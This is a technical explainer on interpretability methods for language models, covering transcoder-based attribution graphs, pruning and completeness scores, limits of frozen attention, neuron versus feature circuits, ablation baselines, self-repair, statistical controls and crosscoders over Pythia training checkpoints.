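SAE edges that cross an MLP layer are hard to generalize to other prompts, because ∂*d*/∂*u* depends on the slopes of many neurons, and those slopes change with the prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one sentence. Patching on that sentence doesn't show whether English surnames would activate the later feature too.

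Transcoders avoid this problem. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly the layer's input activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the layer's output. At a single token, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. Only the activation depends on the prompt. When an attention head carries information from one token to another, the contribution also includes the head's attention weight and a fixed matrix.

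In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to the attribution graphs that Anthropic uses. They trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. To trace a prompt, they replaced every MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction and added back the reconstruction error as a constant. They also froze the attention weights and the normalization layers' divisors at their values on that prompt.

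The result is a local replacement model. On this one prompt it produces exactly the same output as the original, and its only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' own activation functions. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is therefore a simple product, and the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation *h*, the value that goes into its activation function:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t} \qquad\qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

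Here *a*ₛ is the source's activation, and *w* is the sum over all paths from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, either directly through the residual stream or through frozen attention heads. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the output logits.

Training the transcoder takes most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B model takes about 3,844 hours. Several groups have since re-implemented the method, including for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features.

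### One node in detail

Suppose the plural-verb feature at "desk" has a pre-activation of 2.0 from these sources:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural-noun feature at "teachers" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Feature for the start of a phrase, at "near" | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Singular-noun feature at "desk" | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Error nodes | – | – | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.0 |

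The three features explain 1.8 of the 2.0. The trace can continue backward from each feature but stops at the error nodes because they have no incoming edges. The graph shows that 1.2 came from "teachers" through an attention head, but not why the head attended to "teachers".

The table shows how much each source contributes to the pre-activation, but removing a source can change the activation by more than that contribution. Ameisen and colleagues use the JumpReLU activation function, which passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. With a threshold of 1.5, removing the plural-noun feature lowers the pre-activation to 0.8 and switches the plural-verb feature off, so its activation falls by 2.0 instead of 1.2. With a threshold of 1.9, even removing the errors, which contribute 10% of the pre-activation, would switch it off.

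### Pruning and scoring the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. The absolute contributions in the table total 2.6, so the plural-noun feature has a share of 46% and the errors have 8%. A node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths of the product of the shares along each path. If **A** is the matrix of shares, one matrix inversion gives all these sums:

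$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \cdots = (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{A})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

The default pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Influence ignores signs, so a node with a large value may raise the logits, lower them, or do both through paths that cancel out.

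Two scores measure how much of a graph the errors account for. The completeness score is the share of inputs that come from features and tokens instead of errors, with more weight on the inputs to influential nodes. The node in the table would score 0.92. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. It is stricter because an error anywhere on a path ends the trace. If every node received 8% of its input from errors and every path had three steps, the completeness score would be 0.92 but the replacement score would be 0.92³, or about 0.78.

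Cross-layer transcoders have an advantage here because their graphs have shorter paths. On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, scored 0.78 for completeness but only 0.37 for replacement. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

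Pruning lowers these scores because the removed nodes count as errors. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a pruning threshold of 95% kept 236 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.87. The default of 80% kept 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70, and 70% kept 27 nodes and gave a score of 0.58.

### How closely the replacement matches the model

The local replacement model reproduces the original's output only because it includes the transcoder's reconstruction errors. A harder test is to run the model on the reconstructions alone. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the most probable token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens, is probably higher.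 For GPT-2 Small, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59%.

Error nodes can dominate the graph when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the input to the refusal features came from.

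The replacement model can also match the original's output while computing it differently. On 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after an intervention, the replacement and the original changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

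Part of the problem may lie in the design of cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small Boolean logic model with a known circuit. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer. That graph is easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features activate each other in turn. The shorter paths that improve the replacement score can therefore come from skipping steps that the model takes. Ordinary transcoders can also diverge from the model, as Anthropic has shown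 with a toy network that computes absolute values.

Changing the model can also make tracing less reliable, which matters when comparing checkpoints. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and traced the model before and after with the same transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related facts that the edit was not meant to change. A transcoder trained on one checkpoint may therefore fail on another where the model has learned something new, and this may not be apparent from the completeness score alone.

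### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention keeps the edges linear, but the graph then shows only what information a head moved and not why, which for some tasks is the main thing to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that attention finds the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt".

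The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions, which make up many benchmarks. Asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B". The graph attributed this mostly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers searched manually and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these are crucial to the answer. They probably work by directing attention to that option, so the graph had no edges for their effect.

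This limitation applies to the graph, not to attribution scores in general. Ordinary gradients pass through the attention weights, so a feature that works by redirecting attention can have a high attribution score for the margin even if the graph shows no strong path from it. This mismatch is a good reason to examine the attention heads.

Tracing attention requires scoring pairs of features. Before the softmax, and with the normalization divisors fixed, a head's attention score from token *t* to token *s* is a sum over every feature *j* at *t* and every feature *k* at *s*, plus terms for the errors and constants:

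$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k} f_j(t)\,f_k(s)\;\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\,\mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{v}_k$$

Here **v** is a feature's decoder direction and **W** is a fixed matrix for the head. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a large term might pair a feature for "the current word is Aunt" with one for "the previous word was Aunt". This method is difficult to use because there are so many pairs. With 100 active features at each token, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. The behavior may also be spread over several heads, so no single head's pairs explain it. Kamath and colleagues developed this kind of attention attribution later in 2025. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention in their 2026 library, and call attention attribution an important next step.

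### Features or neurons

The strongest argument for learned features used to be that they gave much smaller circuits than neurons did. For subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 features, compared with about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the comparison with two changes and got a very different result.

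| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| What counts as a neuron | Coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream | Values inside the MLP, after its nonlinear step |
| Attribution score | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, then relevance patching |
| Neurons needed | About 1,500 for half the performance | 100 to 200 for most or nearly all of it |

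The first change was to use the values inside the MLP layer instead of its output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This makes sense because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors distinct roles for individual neurons. The output matrix then mixes the neurons, so the individual coordinates of the output have no such roles. The second change was to replace integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP), which closed the remaining gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

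The two neuron counts can't be compared directly because the models differ and the newer count covers only MLP neurons, with attention working normally. But Arora and colleagues also tested MLP outputs and SAE features in the same Llama model, which makes their main conclusion much more convincing. The old comparison mostly showed that researchers had picked the wrong neurons. The result also held when Arora and colleagues scored neurons without corrupted prompts, which is encouraging for benchmark questions that have no natural counterpart to use as a corrupted prompt.

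Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperform neurons in both interpretability and graph quality. However, their neuron baseline kept only neurons with high activations. Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the most obvious comparison, running the same gradient-based tracing on all the neurons.

The nodes of a graph can also be neurons. An edge's score is the share of the target neuron's attribution that comes from the source neuron. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, kept roughly 100,000 edges, and still reached a faithfulness above 80%. RelP worked best when it blocked the gradient at intermediate MLP layers, so that each edge measured only the source's direct effect on the target.

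They also traced questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The trace found 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's answer. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases.

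Neuron circuits need no dictionary and have no error nodes, but they are still hard to read. A reasonably complete circuit contains hundreds of neurons, which a person or an automated method has to group and describe. RelP also freezes attention patterns, so these graphs, like those built from transcoders, don't show how the model computes those patterns.

Another weakness of dictionaries is that they depend on the random seed. Two dictionaries of the same kind, trained on the same activations with different seeds, learn partly different features, so a feature in a circuit built with one may have no close match in the other. A claim about a particular feature is therefore stronger if a second dictionary yields a feature with the same role and a similar effect. A given model's neurons are fixed, although a model trained from a different seed would have different neurons too.

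### Similar features with different effects

Even within one dictionary, features that look alike can affect a model's output differently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Both were active on text about the color green and promoted tokens related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

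The two features' connections to later features explained the difference. The first connected to features for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green". The second connected to features for hexadecimal color codes, which web pages use to specify colors. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

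To find these connections, they needed weights that apply across many prompts. The dot product of a decoder and an encoder direction is the same for every prompt, but it can be large even for two features that are never active together, since so many directions share the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight it by how active the two features are together. For a source *i*, a target *j* and a dot product *V*ᵢⱼ, the weight is

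$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

where **E** is the average over a large sample of text. If the dot product is 0.5 and the source has an average activation of 2 when the target is active, the weight is 1.0. If they are never active together, it is zero. This also means that the measure misses a feature whose role is to keep another one switched off, and it leaves out connections that run through attention heads.

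Anthropic tested whether these weights help predict effects, using ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when given examples of text that activates each feature, 0.446 when also given the tokens each feature promotes, and 0.355 when the later features were added. The experiment was small and preliminary, and even the best score is much closer to chance than to perfect. Researchers therefore still need to intervene on a feature to determine its effect, even when they have its description and connections.

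### From one prompt to a task

An attribution graph covers one prompt, and another prompt from the same task can use different features. Goodfire traced the Greater-Than prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" in GPT-2 Small, then measured the features it found on about 100 versions of the prompt with other years. One feature affected the answer only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. A graph for 1750 would not have included it, and would presumably have included others absent from the 1711 graph.

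More general features are not always available. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries made this worse because their features tend to be more specific. Averaging can therefore miss important features. If each of the twelve prompts had its own "say during" feature with a score of 0.6, each feature would average only 0.05 over the set and might fall below the threshold, even though a feature of this kind matters on every prompt.

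One remedy is to group features with the same role before averaging, which gives the group in this example an average of 0.6. Ameisen and colleagues do this by hand and call the groups supernodes. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. Manual grouping takes a lot of work and relies on someone judging correctly that the features do the same thing. This is easy to get wrong, as the example of the two "green" features shows.

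The way scores are combined also matters. Friedman and Song offer a tool, which they have not evaluated, that pools a feature's scores over several phrasings of the same fact with a power mean. For *M* phrasings with non-negative scores *s*ₚ, it is

$$\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{p=1}^{M} s_p^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Suppose one feature scores 0.4 on each of four phrasings and another scores 1.6 on one and zero on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 0.4. With ρ = ½, the first feature has 0.4 and the second has 0.1, so the ranking favors features that recur. With ρ = 2, the second has 0.8, so the ranking favors features that score high on a single phrasing. The tool also discards features whose activation rises on some phrasings and falls on others. That is reasonable for rephrasings of one fact, but a similar rule for a whole benchmark, discarding features whose scores change sign between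 questions, would be a mistake because it would remove features such as the one that promotes the letter A.

Pooling graphs for correct answers also leaves out features that were inactive on those questions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and facts suppress features that make the model say it can't answer. On a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining features active in either. The equivalent for a benchmark is to trace both the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and to include every feature active in either set.

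## Testing traced features by removing and keeping them

An attribution ranking predicts which features matter to the task metric. Researchers check it with two tests on a whole set of features. To test necessity, they ablate the top *k* features, leave the rest of the model alone and see how far the metric falls. To test sufficiency, they keep the top *k* and ablate all the others. Faithfulness puts the result on a common scale:

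$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m*(*C*) is the average metric when only the features in the set *C* keep their normal activations, *m*(*M*) is the average for the full model, and *m*(∅) is the average with every feature ablated. Suppose the margin is 3.0 for the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If keeping 100 features gives a margin of 2.5, their faithfulness is 2.0/2.5 = 0.8. If some of the ablated features normally lower the margin, keeping the remaining 100 might give a margin of 3.5, for a faithfulness of 1.2.

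Researchers can also test necessity by applying the same formula to everything outside the circuit. If removing the 100 features lowers the margin to 0.7, the rest of the model has a faithfulness of 0.08, close to the ideal of zero. Marks and colleagues found that ablating only a few nodes from their feature circuits eliminated the model's performance on agreement, even with all the SAE errors left in. Reproducing that performance took far more nodes, as one would expect if the mechanism has several steps and breaking any one of them stops it.

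Faithfulness has two weaknesses as a measure for benchmarks. When the full model's margin is barely above the fully ablated model's, as it may be on hard questions, small changes in margin produce huge ratios. The circuit can also match the full model's average margin while giving different answers. If the full model has margins of 3 and 1 on two questions and the circuit has 5 and −1, both average 2, so faithfulness is 1, but accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

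### When separate effects don't add up

Even exact measurements of each feature's effect may not predict the effect of removing several together. The table shows three metrics that depend on two features, *f*₁ and *f*₂. Both features have an activation of 1, and every metric starts at 1.

| Metric | Loss from removing *f*₁ | Loss from removing *f*₂ | Sum of separate losses | Loss from removing both | Metric with only *f*₁ kept |
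|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| max(*f*₁, *f*₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *f*₁ × *f*₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With the maximum, either feature alone is enough, so a ranking based on single ablations would discard both. With the product, removing either one causes the full loss, so the separate losses add up to twice the total.

For the product, IG gives each feature a score of 0.5, because each feature's gradient is the other's value, which averages 0.5 along the path. For the maximum, if the activations are 1 and 0.9, IG gives *f*₁ a score of 1 and *f*₂ a score of 0, because *f*₁ is larger along the whole path. But removing *f*₁ alone lowers the metric by only 0.1.

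An interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. It is 1 for the maximum and −1 for the product. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the effect of patching a set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction for every pair, triple and larger group. Twenty features have over a million such groups, so measuring each interaction is impractical, but ablating the whole set and subtracting the separate effects gives their total.

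In GPT-2 small's 26-head IOI circuit, replacing the heads' outputs with their values from a prompt without a repeated name lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, since replacing them alone lowers it by 1.44, but they shift the output towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced. The formula therefore gives a faithfulness of 0.61 for the circuit and −0.29 for the other heads.

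Interactions are smaller when the clean and corrupted prompts are closer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads in GPT-2 small by patching corrupted values into the clean run, and again by patching clean values into the corrupted run. For agreement sentences, the two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.996. On IOI with the less closely matched prompts, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Results from single-word changes may therefore poorly predict results on benchmark questions whose corrupted versions differ more from the originals.

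### Self-repair

Some interactions arise from self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation. Wang and colleagues first described it in the IOI circuit, where "backup" heads contributed more after the heads that normally copy the name were ablated.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how later layers compensate for a disrupted layer in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using factual prompts. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output from another prompt, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the top answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout does not explain the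 compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. They found that self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's direct contribution.

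They attributed perhaps 30% of it to the final normalization layer, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the layer divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that is left. If the divisor is *S* before the ablation and *S*′ after it, the right token's logit is *ℓ*, and the head's direct contribution changes by *d*, the logit changes by

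$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

If the logit is 15, the direct loss is 0.5 and the divisor ratio is only 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The change in the divisor offsets more than half of the direct loss, without any change in later heads or neurons.

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensation is already present before the ablation. Suppose a feature adds 2.0 to the margin directly, and a later neuron subtracts 0.3 for every unit the feature adds, or 0.6 in total. Ablating the feature removes both effects, so the margin falls by 1.4. This looks like repair to anyone who expected a fall of 2.0, but no backup has switched on, and 1.4 is the feature's total effect.

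They tested the idea on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half the total effect. They set these neurons to several values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart, and measured how the contributions of later neurons and other directions changed. Of 81 directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. Straight lines fitted to three values predicted the responses at other values in that range fairly well, with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. However, they studied only one task and had picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share that opposes the signal may differ elsewhere.

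This kind of opposition is common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families. Scaling one layer's output up or down changed the next layer's opposition roughly linearly. GPT-2, which is used in much of the work on self-repair, did not show this pattern.

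Proportional opposition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads from GPT-2 small, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they then held eight known backup heads at their original outputs, it fell by a further 0.57, so changes in those heads had caused some of the recovery. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main heads were gone, while three others hardly changed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured 0.97 logits of repair in GPT-2 XL after ten heads were ablated. Of this, 0.51 came from MLP layers and from heads not known to suppress the answer, although that figure doesn't separate dormant backups from proportional responses.

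A gradient-based attribution score already includes a later neuron's proportional opposition because the gradient passes through that neuron. But the gradient for a completely dormant backup can be zero, which makes the backup look the same as an irrelevant component. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each component's effect before and after removing the main heads, then rank components by the increase. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best ranking from the intact model. Comparing gradient estimates before and after the removal did almost as well. One could do the same for a benchmark by ablating the top features, tracing again, and adding any features whose scores have risen sharply.

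### Choosing the replacement value

Every ablation replaces the original value with another. Zero is a simple choice but may be far outside a component's normal range. If a neuron's activation always lies between 1 and 3, later layers have never received a 0 from it, so zeroing it may ruin the answer for reasons unrelated to the task. Rushing and Nanda also found the opposite error, where zeroing one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the right token's logit, even when the head had been helping, purely because the normalization changed.

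An average stays closer to normal values, but it can still be a value that no prompt produces. For example, a feature that activates at 4 on half the questions and 0 on the rest averages 2. A counterfactual value comes from a real prompt, but it leaves anything the two prompts share in place. Mixing activations from two prompts can also create a combination that neither would produce.

Ahmad and colleagues put all three on one scale, where +1 is the original activation, −1 is the activation on the counterfactual prompt, and 0 is halfway between them. The table applies this scale to a neuron with an average activation of 2.

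| Original and counterfactual activations | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 and 2.5 | −11 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 and 0 | −1 | 1/3 | −1 |

On the first pair, mean ablation removes the difference between the prompts, while zero ablation moves the neuron one and a half times as far as the counterfactual does. On the second pair, the neuron barely distinguishes the prompts, so zero ablation is an extreme intervention. The last row is typical of a sparse feature that is absent from the counterfactual prompt, for which zero and counterfactual ablation are identical. Ablating only a few sparse features therefore avoids some of this problem, but the sufficiency test ablates thousands at once, which can leave a residual stream unlike any the model normally produces.

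These choices affect published results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined the IOI circuit and found that its faithfulness depended on whether the test ablated whole components or the connections between them. Replacing activations with values from individual counterfactual prompts gave lower faithfulness than replacing them with averages, and averages over more prompts gave higher faithfulness. Marks and colleagues use a separate average for each token position, which makes sense for templated prompts but has no obvious equivalent for benchmark questions of different lengths.

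Some effects are large enough that the choice of replacement value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a task in which the examples in the prompt give sums that are one too high and the model has to continue the pattern. Ablating a group of heads made the model return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacements were zeros, averages or values specific to each question. A claim about a benchmark is more convincing if it also holds when the replacement value changes.

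### What to compare the result with

Removing a hundred features may lower accuracy simply because it damages the model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore subtract the effect of removing a random set. Their measure of necessity is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

If removing the circuit lowers accuracy from 80% to 30% and removing the random set lowers it to 70%, necessity is 0.50. If removing the random set lowers accuracy to 35%, necessity is only 0.06, and most of the drop depends little on which features are removed.

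Li and Subramani match the random set in size and in the types of component it contains. This control is too lenient for sparse features. If 50 of 98,304 features are active at a token, a random set of 100 contains about 0.05 active features on average, so ablating it does almost nothing. A fair control has to match the traced features' layers, how often and how strongly they are active on the same questions, and the length of the vector that the ablation removes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used edits of the same size and position to show that compensation in a vision model depended on what the ablated blocks had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

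*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured effect of ablating features depends on the control group. Jointly ablating 51 features in Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90. Ablating a similar number of features with equally broad roles raised it by 0.57, while ablating another group, matched by layer and by how often the features were active, had an effect of about zero. The excess loss attributable to the 51 features is therefore 0.33 with the first control and 0.91 with the second. Ablating one feature at a time showed no clear difference between broad and narrow features.

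Researchers should also run the final test on questions they didn't use to select the features. Suppose none of 98,304 features has any effect, and their average scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.02. The highest score will be around 0.09, more than four standard errors above zero, but that feature's expected score on new questions is zero. Li and Subramani trace circuits on 1,000 questions and test them on another 200. Mueller and colleagues go further in their private IOI test, which uses names and objects that don't appear in the public questions. Features in early layers generalize poorly to new words because they often respond to specific tokens, so Marks and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their circuits only from layer 2 onward.

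Searching so many features also requires a stricter statistical threshold. At the usual 5% level, 98,304 features with no effect would produce about 4,900 false positives. Dividing 5% by the number of features gives a threshold of about 0.0000005, which makes even one false positive unlikely but can miss real effects. Ahmad and colleagues use a less strict method, controlling the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. Researchers can also choose 100 features on one set of questions and test only those features on a second set, which raises the threshold to 0.0005.

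Finally, a feature that matters to every task may pass all these tests even if it has no role specific to the benchmark. Li and Subramani compare the effects of removing a task's own circuit and removing other tasks' circuits. Gong and colleagues check how much their ablations change predictions on unrelated text. Researchers studying features can ablate the same set on unrelated benchmarks and see whether those scores also fall.

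### Features from random models

Readable descriptions and accurate reconstructions can make a dictionary look trustworthy even when it comes from a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. The features' interpretability scores and the reconstruction quality were similar to those from trained models in many settings. Even a random model gives each token its own embedding, so a feature that is active on the word "near" can have a clear description without being part of any learned computation.

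*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests keeping the trained model and randomizing the dictionary. This is the paper by Korznikov and colleagues that contains the experiment with partly frozen SAEs. The SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values explained as much of the variance in the activations as a standard, fully trained SAE. The paper makes the same comparison for probing and causal editing, which researchers had used as evidence that SAEs find the model's real features.

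One control is to trace a random model, which has no benchmark performance to explain. If this still produces a tidy graph with convincing labels, such a graph is not evidence of a learned mechanism. Another control is to trace the same benchmark questions with a partly random dictionary and compare its faithfulness with the trained dictionary's at each number of features. If the partly random dictionary does as well, the ablation effects are still real, because changing any direction in a model can change its output. But the researchers lose their reason for thinking that the trained dictionary's features are the units the model uses.

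## Features that form in pre-training and the task scores that rise with them

Tracing a finished model can show which features it uses on a task, but not when those features formed or whether the score rose as a result. To find out, researchers compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

These comparisons can support claims of different strength. The weakest is that a feature appears at about the time a score rises, which only requires knowing when each happened. A stronger claim is that changing the feature in a checkpoint from that time changes the score. The strongest is that the feature's formation caused the rise. Ablating the feature can't establish this, because the model might have learned the task some other way if the feature had never formed.

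### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder over checkpoints reads the activations that all the checkpoints produce on the same token. For a token *x* and a checkpoint *θ* with activation vector **a**^θ(*x*), it computes

$$f_i(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta}\mathbf{e}_i^{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{a}^{\theta}(x)+\beta_i\Big)\qquad\qquad \mathbf{a}^{\theta}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,\mathbf{v}_i^{\theta}+\mathbf{b}^{\theta}+\boldsymbol\epsilon^{\theta}(x)$$

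Here **e** and **v** are the feature's encoder and decoder directions, *β* and **b** are constants, **ε** is the reconstruction error, and *σ* sets small values to zero. The first sum runs over all checkpoints, so they share one activation for feature *i*.

The length of **v**ᵢ^θ, called the decoder norm, indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint *θ*. If a checkpoint doesn't represent plural nouns, adding a plural-noun direction to its reconstruction increases both the error and the sparsity penalty, so training shrinks that decoder vector towards zero. Ge and colleagues checked this by training linear probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. Probe error and decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.867, so features with larger norms were generally easier to predict from the activations.

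Because checkpoints share activations, a feature can be active at an early checkpoint mainly on evidence from a later one. Suppose the encoder gets 0.2 from an early checkpoint and 2.8 from the final one, for an activation of 3.0. If the decoder norms are 0.1 and 1.0, the feature adds a vector of length 0.3 to the early reconstruction and 3.0 to the final one. Ge and colleagues limit this problem by switching a feature off at any checkpoint where its activation times its decoder norm is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this feature would be off at the early checkpoint. When a feature is above the threshold, however, ablating it at an early checkpoint can still subtract its direction from tokens where the evidence for it comes mainly from later checkpoints.

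### When features form in Pythia

In a study presented at ICLR 2026, Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints released for each model, which run from step 0 to step 143,000. They took all 20 checkpoints from before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of training. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features, for the output of layer 6 in Pythia-160M. For Pythia-6.9B, they used 32,768 features at layer 16.

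Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the randomly initialized model, dipped around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and peaked at various times after that. A typical feature's decoder vectors from before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, but later changes in direction were gradual. Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

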